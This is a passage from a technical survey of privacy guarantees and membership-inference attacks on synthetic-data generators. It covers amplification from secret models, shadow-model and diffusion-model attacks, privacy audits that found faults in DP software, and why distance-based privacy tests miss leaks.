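Now suppose the hospital keeps μ* secret and publishes n_syn synthetic results. Everything they reveal about the patients is in their average, because their scatter around it does not depend on μ*. The average differs from X̄ for two independent reasons. The draw of μ* contributes a variance of σ²/n, and the draws of the individual results contribute σ²/n_syn. The average is therefore X̄ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ²(1/n + 1/n_syn), and the table has

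ρ = Δ² / (2σ²(1/n + 1/n_syn)).

| Synthetic results | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Share of the model's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0029 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.87 | 50% |
| 15,625 | 0.030 | 1.21 | 94% |
| No limit | 0.032 | 1.25 | 100% |

The share in the last column is n_syn/(n + n_syn), so secrecy helps most when the synthetic table is small compared with the number of patients. The noise in μ* matters most for large tables. When the hospital used X̄ itself, 15,625 results had ρ = 0.5, and ρ kept rising with every further result. With μ*, ρ can never exceed 0.032.

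The hospital can use the same formula to get more accurate data. Suppose it wants to publish 1,000 results with ρ = 0.032. If it relies on post-processing, it must add noise with variance 0.001 to μ*. Sampling adds another 0.001, so the average of the table has a typical error of 0.045. If the hospital counts the sampling noise towards privacy, it needs no other noise and can use X̄ itself, which reduces the error to 0.032. However, this guarantee weakens with each additional table and fails if the model leaks.

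Neunhoeffer and colleagues give different numbers for this generator. They add up the losses as if the hospital drew a fresh mean for every synthetic result, which gives almost exactly 0.032 for 1,000 results, twice the true value. For publishing μ*, their formula appears to multiply by n where it should divide, so it gives a ρ of 32,000 instead of 0.032. They therefore conclude that the model's own guarantee is better only for tables of more than about a billion records. With the formula corrected and their method of adding up losses unchanged, the threshold is just over 1,000 records.

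### When users choose the seeds

*Privacy Amplification Through Synthetic Data*, by Pierquin and colleagues, studies a generator with a larger set of private numbers. The generator multiplies a seed of d numbers by a d × k table of weights to produce a synthetic record of k numbers. The hospital fits the weights by linear regression on its private records and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each weight. One patient can shift the weights by at most Δ, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so publishing the noisy weights has ρ = Δ²/(2σ²).

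The same team studies this kind of generator again in *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release*, but with different symbols. The 2025 paper uses n for the number of columns, l for the number of synthetic records and m for the number of patients. The 2026 paper and the formulas below use k, n_syn and n, respectively. In both papers, d is the length of the seed.

A user who can submit d seeds can recover all the noisy weights, but Pierquin and colleagues show that a single seed can be enough to cause the same privacy loss as releasing the model. Suppose the generator has two weights and one output column, the noise has σ = 1, and Mary's record would raise the weights by 0.3 and 0.4. This shift has a length of 0.5, which is half the standard deviation of the noise. A user who submits the seed (3, 4) receives three times the first weight plus four times the second.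 Mary's record shifts this output by 2.5, and its noise has a standard deviation of 5. The ratio is still one half, so the user learns as much about Mary from this one number as from both weights. The seed (4, −3) would reveal nothing about her, because the two changes cancel out. An attacker who knows both candidate datasets, as differential privacy assumes, can work out which seed to use.

When records have several columns, one patient's record can shift the model's weights in several directions at once. The output from a single seed reflects only part of that shift, so it may reveal less than the weights do. Pierquin and colleagues expect this for realistic datasets. But for every seed, they also construct two neighbouring datasets for which the output reveals as much as the weights, and a differential privacy guarantee has to cover those datasets too.

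They find the same problem with noisy gradient descent, which, like DP-SGD, adds noise at every training step. If the model is trained until it settles, then for any two datasets that differ only in the value it should predict for one patient, the user can find a seed whose output reveals as much as the final weights.

Users who control only part of the seed can also recover the weights of a linear generator if they can request enough records. Suppose a user can set the first entry of the seed to 1, and the hospital draws the other entries at random with mean 0. Averaging many records cancels out the random parts and leaves the first row of weights. The user can then repeat this for each of the other entries. Products that let customers request particular kinds of record, such as patients over 90, may allow a similar attack, but neither paper analyses this.

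The hospital also has to keep the seeds secret after using them. Researchers often publish the starting value of their random-number generator so others can reproduce their results. If the hospital did this, an outsider with the code could regenerate the seeds and solve for the weights from d records.

### Hidden seeds and a few records

Secrecy starts to help when the hospital draws the seeds from a normal distribution centred on 0 and hides them. Consider records with one column. Each is a sum of d products, each product being a seed entry times a noisy weight. Its expected value is 0 whatever the weights are, so Mary's record can affect only how widely the synthetic records scatter. If the seed entries have variance 1, the variance of a synthetic record is

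dσ² + ‖v‖²,

where ‖v‖ is the length of the list of weights before the hospital adds noise, meaning the square root of the sum of their squares.

Suppose the seed has d = 100 entries, σ is 1 and the weights have length 10, which is close to the worst case for privacy. If Mary's record increases the length by 0.5, the variance of a synthetic record rises from 200 to about 210. Someone who has the weights looks for a shift of half a standard deviation, while someone who has one synthetic record has to detect a 5% change in variance from a single number. To leading order, Pierquin and colleagues find that the Rényi divergence for one such record is 1/(2d) of the divergence for the weights, or 1/200 in this example.

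This factor describes normal distributions that approximate the synthetic records, and the error of the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/d. That doesn't prove the factor holds for the records themselves, because Rényi divergence gives heavy weight to rare outputs, where the approximation may be inaccurate. Pierquin and colleagues therefore estimated the divergence numerically. Their estimates fell roughly in proportion to 1/d when Δ was smaller than the noise, but the calculation included an unknown constant, which they set to 1.

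If the hospital publishes n_syn records with k columns each, the leading factor is at most about

n_syn · k / (2(d − k)).

The bound rises with every value the hospital publishes, much as privacy losses add up under composition. The model's own guarantee still applies, so the lower of the two bounds holds. For a table of 1,000 rows and five columns, the factor falls below 1 only if the seed has more than about 2,500 entries. The normal approximation fails altogether when the seed is too short for the table's size.

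Pierquin and colleagues criticise their earlier bound more severely in their later paper. Converting the improved part of the bound into an (ε, δ) guarantee gives a δ of at least order k√(n_syn/d), whatever ε is. Keeping δ below 1/1,000 for a hospital with 1,000 patients would require a seed with more than a million entries to release a single one-column record, ignoring constants. The earlier bound also gives no improvement when Δ is small compared with the noise, as it is for a model that is already well protected.

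### Unlimited records from a linear generator

As the hospital publishes more records, the benefit of secrecy vanishes for the blood test generator, because the average of the synthetic results converges to μ*. *Privacy Amplification Persists under Unlimited Synthetic Data Release* proves that the benefit does not vanish for the linear generator. In 2025, Pierquin and colleagues took the seemingly natural view that it should vanish, since with enough records an outsider could measure the output distribution as precisely as they like, detect the smallest change in it and reconstruct the model. They attribute the same view to Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying observable privacy in differentially private generative models under black-box access*.

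Let Z be the table of hidden seeds, with one seed per row, and V the table of noisy weights. The synthetic table is ZV. For given weights, each synthetic record follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and k × k covariance matrix VᵀV, which contains the variance of each column and the covariance of each pair. This matrix fully determines the distribution, so an outsider with unlimited records can work out VᵀV but nothing else about V.

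When records have one column, VᵀV is the squared length of the list of weights. The weights (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have length 5, so both produce synthetic records with variance 25, and no one can tell from the records which weights were used, however many they see. With 100 seed entries and five columns, the model has 500 weights, but VᵀV contains only 15 different numbers.

The blood test generator has no such ambiguity, because every value of μ* produces a different distribution. Secrecy can still help under unlimited release only if different models produce the same distribution and some of the patient's effect on the model leaves that distribution unchanged. For example, if Mary's record changed the direction of the list of weights but not its length, the synthetic records would reveal nothing about her.

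Pierquin and colleagues prove that the privacy loss of a synthetic table never exceeds the loss from publishing VᵀV, and approaches it as the table grows. A bound for VᵀV therefore covers tables of every size. They also estimated the loss numerically for one-column records and seeds of up to ten entries. The loss rose quickly with the number of records, then levelled off below the loss for the weights. With longer seeds, it took more records to reach that level.

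### How much does secrecy gain?

Pierquin and colleagues measure the weights in units of the noise, so that σ = 1. Let R be the larger of the two lengths that the weights have, before noise, under two neighbouring datasets. For small Δ, publishing unlimited synthetic records causes at most about

2R² / (2R² + d − 1)

times the privacy loss of publishing the weights.

A rough calculation for one column explains the form of this expression. An outsider learns the squared length of the noisy weights. If Mary's record lengthens the weights by Δ, the squared length increases by about 2RΔ, against noise with a standard deviation of √(2d + 4R²). Someone who could see the noisy weights would look for a shift of Δ against noise with a standard deviation of 1. For small shifts, the privacy loss is proportional to the square of the shift-to-noise ratio. The privacy loss from the squared length is therefore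 about 4R²/(2d + 4R²), or 2R²/(2R² + d), times the loss from the weights, which is almost the same as the bound. A longer seed hides Mary better because the noise in all d weights affects the squared length. Larger weights increase her effect on the squared length and so hide her less well.

The gain comes with a loss of accuracy that the factor alone does not show. The privacy noise adds d to the variance of a one-column synthetic record, for a total of about R² + d.

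| R | Seed length d | Bound on the share of the model's privacy loss | Share of the records' variance due to privacy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.18 | 91% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.96 | 9% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 99% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.67 | 50% |

Keeping the model secret removes most of the privacy loss only when the records are mostly noise. Researchers could subtract the expected noise variance, but at R = 1 and d = 10 the variance from the real data is 1, while the random error in the variance from the noise is about 4.9. At R = 10 and d = 10, the data are much more accurate, but secrecy removes only about 4% of the loss.

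The gain also depends on a limit on R. Suppose one dataset gives weights of length t and its neighbour gives weights of length t + Δ in the same direction. If t is very large, noise in the other directions hardly changes the length, so the length reveals as much about the patient as the weights do. The factor approaches 1 as t increases, so without a limit on the length of the weights, the hospital cannot claim any improvement over the model's guarantee.

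The hospital can enforce a limit by shrinking any list of weights that is too long before it adds the noise. It has to choose the limit without looking at the patient records. The regression in the 2025 paper has a built-in limit because it penalises large weights and assumes bounded data. Some methods for training GANs with differential privacy clip the weights at every step. Pierquin and colleagues also mention weight decay, a common technique that pulls weights towards zero during training but does not by itself set a hard limit.

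The factor in the table holds only in the limit of small Δ, and its error at any actual Δ is unknown, so the hospital cannot use it in a formal guarantee. Pierquin and colleagues also prove a bound that holds for every Δ, but it is much looser. For R = 1, α = 2 and a shift as large as the noise, the Rényi divergence for the weights is 1. The general bound reduces this to 0.50 with a seed of 100 entries, but with ten entries it gives 1.09, which is worse than the guarantee for the weights. If the shift is a tenth of the noise, the general bound improves on the model's guarantee only for seeds of more than about 800 entries, whereas under the formula for small Δ, ten entries would give a fivefold gain. Small shifts are the usual case for a hospital with many patients, because one patient's influence on a regression shrinks as the number of patients grows. Pierquin and colleagues do not expect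 the general bound to be tight, so the true gain is probably larger than the bound implies.

### An audit of autoencoders

To test whether a neural network behaves similarly, Pierquin and colleagues attacked variational autoencoders trained with DP-SGD. They used two neighbouring datasets of four records, with three yes/no columns. In one dataset, one record had "yes" in every column and the other three had "no" in every column. The other dataset had two records of each kind. The attacker received 10 to 1,000 synthetic records and had to decide which dataset the autoencoder had been trained on.

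Pierquin and colleagues built the attack from shadow models, which an attacker trains on known data to learn what their output looks like. They used 3,000 shadow models to train the attack, 1,000 to tune it and 1,000 to test it. Three yes/no columns allow only eight different records, so eight counts summarise any synthetic dataset, however large. They therefore consider the attack close to the best possible.

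The attack's AUC rose quickly with the number of synthetic records and then levelled off. It levelled off at a lower value for autoencoders with longer seeds, which ranged from 4 to 128 entries. Both results match the pattern for linear generators.

The experiment is weak evidence that secrecy caused the pattern. Amplification is the difference between what an attacker can learn from the model and what they can learn from its synthetic records, but Pierquin and colleagues report attacks only on the records. Autoencoders with longer seeds also have more weights, and DP-SGD adds noise to each weight, so these models may have learned less about the data. In addition, the theory requires a limit on the size of the weights, which the training did not impose.

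The autoencoders had little formal protection to amplify. Each took 50 training steps on all four records, with noise equal to the clipping threshold. By the usual accounting, that gives ε ≈ 59 at δ = 10⁻⁵ if neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing a record, and more if they differ by replacing one, as the two datasets in this experiment do. An attack that levels off below certainty shows that the synthetic records reveal less than this ε allows, but not what privacy guarantee a hospital could prove at a useful ε.

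### From linear generators to neural networks

The proofs apply to linear generators whose weights receive Gaussian noise after training. A network of several linear layers with no nonlinear functions between them is still a linear generator, so unlimited synthetic records again reveal only the covariances. The analysis also covers a nonlinear generator if the hospital trains only the first layer on patient records and takes the other layers from a public model. The first layer turns the seeds into ZV, and everything the public layers do to ZV is post-processing. The hospital would still have to limit the size of the first layer's weights and prove how much one patient can change them.

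For other neural networks, Pierquin and colleagues suggest approximating the generator by a linear one. They show for a small two-layer network that the approximation is good when the seeds vary little. This does not yet give a privacy guarantee, because they measure the error by Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move one generator's outputs to match the other's. Two distributions can be close in this sense and still be easy to tell apart. If one generator always produces 5 and another always produces 5.001, their Wasserstein distance is only 0.001, but a single record distinguishes them.

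Ge and colleagues instead ask how much an outsider can detect through a fixed interface that provides only synthetic data, leaving the model's formal guarantee unchanged. They measure how similarly two models trained with DP-SGD behave, since models with quite different weights can produce similar output. They then argue that the many random numbers in a seed make the output approximately Gaussian, and use this to estimate how well an outsider could distinguish the two models. By their estimates, distinguishing them gets harder with more training records and longer effective seeds. Additional releases make it easier, but less than proportionally.

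The generator with a drawn mean follows the same pattern. Its first 1,000 synthetic results have ρ = 0.016, and the next 1,000 add only 0.0053. For this generator, the slowdown is part of an exact guarantee. Ge and colleagues propose using their estimates to audit models after training. A hospital could use them to judge how much a typical attacker might learn, but it would still have to report the model's ε.

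Research on hiding intermediate weights, another form of secrecy, gives some reason for caution about neural networks. DP-SGD's standard guarantee covers the weights after every training step, but most organisations publish only the final ones. For some convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, hiding the earlier weights provably gives a much better guarantee, which stops getting worse after enough steps. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) shows that this improvement does not extend to non-convex losses in general. Neural networks usually have non-convex losses, so hospitals that train them cannot claim the improvement merely because they hide the intermediate weights.

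## What have attacks learned from released synthetic data?

Nobody has proved how much privacy a hospital gains by hiding the weights of an ordinary neural network, so researchers attack generators and count how often they can tell who was in the training data. The results depend on whether the attacker has only the synthetic table, also knows how the hospital trained the model, can query the model, or holds its weights. Papers use "black-box" for different levels of access. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, use it for an attacker who has the synthetic table but not the model, while Ganev and De Cristofaro use it for one who can query the model.

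### The shadow-model experiment

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Mary's record was in the hospital's training data. The attacker has the published synthetic table, similar patient records from elsewhere and a copy of the hospital's training program. A shadow-model attack then works as follows:

1. Draw many training tables from the similar records.
2. Train generators on these tables, both with and without Mary's record. These are the shadow models.
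3. Generate synthetic tables from every shadow model and label each one "with Mary" or "without Mary".
4. Reduce each synthetic table to a short list of numbers, such as column means, category counts or correlations.
5. Train a classifier to predict the label from these numbers, and apply it to the hospital's table.

The fourth step helps because one patient's influence is spread over thousands of values. The attack can work even if no synthetic row resembles Mary's, since her record may have shifted an average or widened a range. An attacker who has the model can run the same experiment on its weights instead of the synthetic tables it generates.

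### With only the synthetic table

An attacker who doesn't know how the hospital trained the generator cannot build faithful shadow models. The simplest alternative is a distance attack, which checks whether any synthetic row lies unusually close to Mary's record, but this is a poor test. Annamalai and colleagues ran a distance attack and a shadow-model attack on the same generators. In nine of 24 experiments, the shadow-model attack had an AUC of at least 0.95 while the distance attack did about as well as guessing. The target's record had changed the synthetic table's statistics but not the distance between that record and the nearest synthetic row.

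*Privacy Auditing Synthetic Data Release through Local Likelihood Attacks* (2025) notes that membership inference on synthetic data has had limited success. It proposes an attack that requires no knowledge of the model or its training. The attack uses likelihood ratios to estimate how strongly a candidate record influenced the synthetic data, which can reveal that the generator has overfitted to some records.

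In *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025) make the stronger claim that synthetic data reveals membership even to an attacker with no real data. Their attacker groups synthetic records into clusters and takes the most central record of each, the medoid. The attack counts as a success if the medoid lies close to a real record. They tested six generators on four public datasets, including Adult, a table of about 49,000 US census records.

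This experiment does not measure membership, because Mustaquim and colleagues trained each generator on the full dataset and had no one outside the training data for comparison. A medoid represents a common kind of person, and any accurate generator will produce records of such people whether or not a particular one of them was in the training data. The attacker also cannot tell which medoids are close to real records without having those records.

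The paper's reported figures also conflict. According to its summary, fewer than 10% of the medoids from differentially private generators lay within a distance of 0.1 of a real record on Adult. But its table of distances shows that 90% of the medoids lay within 0.052 for one of these generators, PrivBayes, which fits a network of related columns to noisy counts. The study therefore describes how close particular synthetic datasets came to the real ones, and provides little evidence of what the generators or the release procedure reveal about any one person.

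### With knowledge of the training method

Stadler and colleagues ran the shadow-model experiment in 2022, when vendors were presenting synthetic data as a replacement for older anonymisation methods. They attacked three generators without privacy protection, each trained on 1,000 records from Adult or a table of Texas hospital stays. The attacker had 10,000 similar records and trained ten shadow models. The targets from each dataset were five randomly chosen records and five outliers, such as patients with very high charges. Stadler and colleagues measured the attacker's advantage, which is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

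For the random records, the advantage was close to 0. For four of the five Texas outliers, the advantage was above 0.2 with every generator. For one of them, it was above 0.995 with a GAN, so the attacker was almost never wrong. Even a generator that models each column separately gave an advantage of more than 0.68 against one census record when the attacker looked at correlations between columns. Exposure depends on which statistics the attacker examines and which ones the generator preserves, so Stadler and colleagues concluded that a data holder cannot predict who will remain at risk.

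These results describe the release procedure, because the experiment repeated both training and sampling. They do not show that synthetic data is always worse than older methods. Stadler and colleagues also tested a procedure based on NHS England guidance, which groups rare categories, caps extreme values and deletes some rows. At least one attack on this procedure reached an advantage of 0.7 or more against three of the five Texas outliers. With synthetic data from an unprotected network of columns, the advantage against the same three was at most 0.52 when the attacker used simple summary statistics. But another outlier, whom the older procedure had protected completely, was easier to detect from the synthetic data, with an advantage of 0.38.

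Chung and colleagues report that a follow-up study corrected flaws in the experimental design and found a better balance between privacy and utility than the paper did.

Newer attacks target diffusion models. *MIDST Challenge at SaTML 2025* (Shafieinejad, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 71 participants attacked models that were each trained, without differential privacy, on 20,000 transactions from a Czech bank. The organisers supplied the training data of 30 models so that participants could use them as shadow models, and tested the final attacks on 20 others. They scored each attack by the share of training records it identified at a 10% false positive rate, where guessing would identify 10%. Using only the synthetic tables, the best team identified 25%, or 23% when the generator also produced linked tables, such as those on clients and loans.

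The attack would be of limited use for searching a large population. If the 20,000 training transactions came from a pool of a million, the attack would correctly flag 5,000 of them and wrongly flag 98,000 others. About 5% of the flagged transactions would be training records, compared with 2% of the whole pool.

However, the competition tested single transactions. The bank had about 5,300 clients, so a training set of 20,000 transactions contains about four per client on average. Someone who combined the evidence from all of a client's transactions might learn more about that client than these scores suggest.

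### With queries to the model

*The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) directly compares what an attacker can learn from synthetic texts with what an attacker can learn from the language model that wrote them. The researchers added test texts, known as canaries, to a set of film reviews or news articles. Each canary had a 50% chance of inclusion, and they repeated the included ones 12 times to make leakage easier to measure. They then fine-tuned a language model on the combined texts without privacy protection and used it to generate as many synthetic texts as there were real ones.

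One attacker queried the model for the probability it assigned to each canary. The other saw only the model's synthetic texts and used them to estimate the probability of each pair of neighbouring words in the canary. Both knew the rest of the training data and had four shadow models for comparison. The table shows the results for film reviews.

| Canary | AUC, querying the model | AUC, synthetic texts only | TPR at a 1% FPR, querying the model | TPR at a 1% FPR, synthetic texts only |
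|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real review | 0.911 | 0.741 | 14.8% | 10.4% |
| Unusual machine-written text | 0.999 | 0.620 | 97.2% | 4.2% |

Anyone who can query the model can also generate synthetic texts from it, so the best attack that queries the model is at least as strong as the best attack that uses only the texts. Meeus and colleagues found that a canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be as exposed through the synthetic texts as through the model.

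As the canaries became stranger, the attack on the model kept improving, while the attack on the synthetic texts fell towards guessing. The model memorises strange texts well, but an ordinary prompt for a film review rarely leads it to write anything similar. In tables, by contrast, Stadler and colleagues had found that outliers were the most exposed, even to attacks that used only the synthetic data. An extreme value in a table can shift a column's average or range.

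Meeus and colleagues found that canaries that began like ordinary reviews and ended strangely were easier to detect from the synthetic texts than canaries that were strange throughout, with an AUC of up to 0.760 compared with 0.673. They suggest that the model can easily start from the ordinary opening and may then continue with traces of what it memorised. Discharge letters may well have this shape, since they combine standard openings with individual details, so publishing synthetic versions could put patients with very rare histories at risk.

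The attack detected small changes in how often words occurred together. On average, about 30 of the word pairs in a 50-word canary appeared somewhere in the synthetic texts when the canary had been in the training data, and 28 when it had not. Eight-word sequences from the canary almost never appeared in either case, so searching the synthetic texts for copied sentences would not have revealed the leak.

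The study is relevant to the privacy of both the model and the texts released from it. Its scores probably overstate the risk to a patient with only one letter in the training data, because the canaries appeared 12 or more times. But they would understate the risk if a hospital published more text than it trained on, because the word-pair attack improved as the number of synthetic texts grew.

### With the model's weights

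In the MIDST competition, the best attack using only the released synthetic data scored 25% for single tables and 23% for linked tables. With access to the model's weights, the best scores rose to 46% and 35%. *Winning the MIDST Challenge* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method of the team that won all four contests.

A diffusion model tends to remove noise slightly better from its training records than from other records. The team added noise to a candidate record and measured the model's error in removing it. With a single fixed pattern of noise, this identified about 25% of the training records at a 10% false positive rate. The team then measured 2,100 errors per record, using different patterns and amounts of noise, and a small neural network trained to combine them identified 45%. When the team did not have the model's weights, it trained its own diffusion model on the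 synthetic table and measured that model's errors.

An established attack on image generators had done little better than guessing against the same tabular model, so anyone who relied on it would have judged the model nearly safe. A similar doubt remains about TabSyn, a second diffusion model in the competition, which few participants attacked. Shafieinejad and colleagues say that attacks on TabSyn may have scored lower either because it resists them better or because participants put less effort into them.

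### Turning attacks into audits

A privacy audit converts an attack's success into a value of ε. Rearranging the limit that differential privacy places on the true positive rate gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If an attack has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5%, for example, ε must be at least about 2.5. Auditors can only estimate these rates, so they use the lowest true positive rate and the highest false positive rate within their confidence intervals.

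Annamalai and colleagues audited six implementations of three differentially private generators: PrivBayes, MST and a GAN called DPWGAN. For each experiment they trained 10,000 models, using up to 6,000 as shadow models, 2,000 to choose the attack's threshold and 2,000 to measure its success. They also built extreme test cases, often datasets with just two records besides the target, to make any leak as visible as possible. The table shows three results for a stated ε of 4.

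| Implementation | ε measured from synthetic tables | ε measured from the model |
|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes (Hazy) | 2.64 | 3.23 |
| MST (SmartNoise) | 0.00 | 3.10 |
| DPWGAN (NIST competition) | 0.00 | 3.02 |

The middle column tests the release procedure, and the last column tests the algorithm's guarantee. For PrivBayes and MST, the attacker needed only the trained model to get close to the stated ε. For DPWGAN, the attacker also had to replace the target's gradient at each training step with one that was easy to recognise. Few outsiders could do this, but DP-SGD's guarantee is supposed to hold even then.

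### Faults in differentially private software

Attacks can show that a program provides less privacy than its stated guarantee. Stadler and colleagues tested published versions of PrivBayes and PATE-GAN, a GAN trained with differential privacy, at ε = 0.1. At that level, an attacker's advantage should be at most e^0.1 − 1, or about 0.105. For two of the five outliers in the Texas data, the advantage was above 0.9, which would require an ε of at least 2.9 if δ is negligible.

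Both programs read the ranges and categories of the columns from the private data, outside the privacy accounting. After Stadler and colleagues supplied this information separately, the advantage fell within the limit for most of the outliers. They could not fully explain the remaining cases, and suspected further faults or overlap between the training data and the source of the ranges.

Two years later, Annamalai and colleagues found the same fault in four of their six implementations. Cormode and colleagues note that PrivBayes has also been used outside research, for national statistics on live births.

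The audit also found less obvious faults. In the Synthcity library, DPWGAN reused the same random seed on every run, so the noise was always the same and hid nothing. An older version of the DataSynthesizer library added too little noise to PrivBayes. The audit measured an ε of 2.03 when the stated ε was 1 and 3.92 when it was 2, so the true ε was about twice the stated one.

Experts had checked the version of DPWGAN entered in the NIST competition and found no violation. But at a stated ε of 0.1, with one record per batch, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of about 36. They believe the program used the exact number of private records to decide when to stop training, so adding one person changed the number of steps. The attack on the synthetic tables revealed this fault, which mainly affected the generator. The attacks on the model examined only the discriminator and missed it.

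Annamalai and colleagues reported the faults to the developers in February 2024. By May, Hazy's program warned users when it took ranges and categories from the data, but the latest version of Synthcity still had both of its faults.

### What a low score can mean

An attack gives only a lower limit on leakage, because a better attack may exist. The diffusion models in the MIDST competition had no differential privacy guarantee. Yet if we treat the winning scores as an audit and ignore sampling error, we can conclude only that ε is at least 0.9 for the synthetic tables and at least 1.5 for the models. A hospital that treated these values as guarantees would wrongly claim strong privacy protection.

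The number of runs also limits the ε an audit can report. Suppose an attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 models trained with the target and 1,000 trained without it. A 95% confidence interval still allows an error rate of about 0.37% in each group, so the audit cannot report an ε above about 5.6. For this reason, Annamalai and colleagues could not detect DataSynthesizer's missing noise at a stated ε of 10. Other formulas raise this limit for generators that use Gaussian noise.

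Average scores can also hide a few exposed patients. If an attack identifies one patient in 100 with certainty and guesses for everyone else, its true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% is about 1.1%, eleven times what guessing achieves. But even that rate doesn't show which patients are exposed. *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Hafner and Sun, 2024) explains that an attack with one decision rule for all records measures average risk. To measure Mary's risk, an auditor must train shadow models with and without her record. Stadler and colleagues did this for each of their targets, while the MIDST scores pool thousands of records.

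When an audit measures much less than the proved ε, either the attack is weak or the proof allows for more leakage than can occur. Giving the attack more access helps show which. For MST at ε = 4, the attack on synthetic tables measured an ε of 0, but the attack on the model measured 3.10. The proof for the model is therefore fairly tight, at least in extreme cases, and the hospital could not use the result of 0 to justify publishing the model. The comparison does not show whether sampling from the model protects the patients or whether a better attack on the tables would detect them.

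Answering that requires knowing the best possible attack. For the blood test generator with a mean drawn once, the best attack uses the average of the synthetic results, and the model's guarantee is a loose bound for a small table. The 2026 autoencoder audit came close to the best possible attack because its tables had only eight possible rows. The hospital's table has 150 million possible rows, and nobody knows the best attack on a table like that.

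The choice of test data can also produce a gap, because differential privacy covers the worst pair of neighbouring datasets and an ordinary table may be far from the worst. Hafner and Sun add that an attacker who is unsure about the other training records will do worse, which makes the measured ε smaller. Real outsiders may be unsure in this way, but the hospital would then be relying on their ignorance of those records.

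Thorough audits take a lot of computing time. Annamalai and colleagues needed between 35 minutes and 14 hours to train 10,000 models on a simplified census table, using a 32-core server. If a hospital's generator took a day to train, 10,000 runs on one machine would take 27 years. According to Hafner and Sun, some audits are practical for datasets with millions of records, but they often assume an attacker who watches or manipulates training. Such an audit can find faults in the training program, but it does not measure what someone could learn from the published table alone.

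## Can a finished synthetic dataset be tested for privacy?

Many organisations decide whether to release a synthetic table by measuring how close its rows are to the real ones. This takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the generator, whereas a thorough audit can take thousands of training runs. A good score does not guarantee privacy, because the same table can come from a safe program or an unsafe one. Recent studies have also found that the usual tests miss most of the leaks that attacks detect, which limits their use even as a warning.

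### Three distance tests

To run the tests, the hospital needs records of real patients that were not used to train the generator. Suppose it has 2,000 patients, trains the generator on 1,000 and keeps the other 1,000 as a holdout set. The holdout patients show how closely a new patient resembles the training data by chance. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) describes the three tests that vendors use most.

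| Test | What the hospital computes for each row | The synthetic table passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Identical match share (IMS) | Whether it exactly matches a training row | The share of matches is no higher than in the holdout set |
| Distance to closest record (DCR) | Its distance to the nearest training row | The 5th percentile is no lower than in the holdout set |
| Nearest-neighbour distance ratio (NNDR) | Its distance to the nearest training row, divided by its distance to the second nearest | The 5th percentile is no lower than in the holdout set |

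The distance usually combines the gaps in numerical columns, such as age, with the number of categorical columns that differ. Vendors use the ratio to protect outliers, since a value near 0 means a row is close to one patient and far from everyone else.

Platzer and Reutterer (2021), in *Holdout-Based Empirical Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*, proposed a variant that checks whether each synthetic row is closer to the training set or to a holdout set of the same size. If about half the rows are closer to the training set, they consider this strong evidence that the generator has learned general patterns and does not depend on individual patients.

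### An outlier that passes

Suppose one training patient is 97 years old, has a rare diagnosis and stayed for 212 days. The generator memorises this record and outputs it as one of 1,000 synthetic rows, with the stay changed to 211 days. The other 999 rows are harmless.

The copy doesn't change the identical match share, because it is one day off. The distance test uses the 5th percentile, which is the 50th smallest of 1,000 distances. Suppose it is 0.200 for the holdout set, and that without the copy the 49th and 50th smallest synthetic distances would have been 0.209 and 0.210. The copy adds a distance near 0 and moves the others up one place, so the 5th percentile falls from 0.210 to 0.209. That is still above the holdout set's 0.200, so the table passes. The copy's distance ratio is also near 0, but one ratio in 1,000 hardly changes the 5th percentile of the ratios. In Platzer and Reutterer's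 variant, the copy raises the share of rows closer to the training set by at most 0.1 percentage points.

A neighbour who knows the patient's age and long stay can find the diagnosis in the synthetic data. The dataset would pass the distance test even with 49 such copies, as long as all the other synthetic rows were at least 0.200 from the training data.

Adding harmless rows can also hide copied records from the tests. Ganev and De Cristofaro built a table with a near-exact copy of every outlier in the training data, then added one very common point, repeated five times for every training record. The table passed all three tests.

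### Loopholes in rules about the output

The tests use averages and percentiles, which can hide a few memorised patients. They also don't check whether the synthetic data exposes the holdout patients. If the hospital published these patients' 1,000 real records unchanged, the table would pass all three tests, because it would be identical to the set it was compared with. Ganev and De Cristofaro use this example to show that a dataset can pass even if it publishes half of the sensitive data.

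An older rule, k-anonymity, has a similar loophole. It requires every combination of identifying details in a file to appear in at least k rows. In a traditional file each row belongs to a different person, so an outsider who finds five matching rows cannot tell which one is Mary's. Cormode and colleagues point out that a synthetic data program can satisfy the rule by outputting each real record k times. With k = 5, the hospital would publish every patient's full record five times, 5,000 rows in all. This would not protect the patients, because each set of five identical rows would describe one person. The identical match test would catch this trick, but the hospital would have to anticipate every other trick too.

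The distance tests also don't specify what an outside attacker knows or wants to learn, so the hospital cannot convert a 5th percentile of 0.209 into the chance that someone will learn Mary's diagnosis.

### Stealing records through the scores

Vendors leak more information if they show customers these scores and let them run the tests on any synthetic table. To find out whether Mary's record was in the training data, a customer can submit a synthetic table twice, once with her record added and once without it. If the number of identical matches changes, her record was in the training data. Ganev and De Cristofaro found that this attack was always right and took less than a second. An attacker who knows everything in Mary's record except her diagnosis can test each possible diagnosis the same way.

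Their main attack, ReconSyn, recovers whole records without starting from a known patient. It assumes that the customer can generate tables, add or remove rows and see the scores of tables that pass:

1. Generate synthetic rows and group them into clusters to find the sparse regions where outliers probably lie.
2. Measure the distance from one candidate row to the nearest patient by submitting it with many copies of a common row whose distance is already known.
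3. If the distance is 0, the candidate is a real record. If it is small, change one column at a time and keep the changes that bring the candidate closer.

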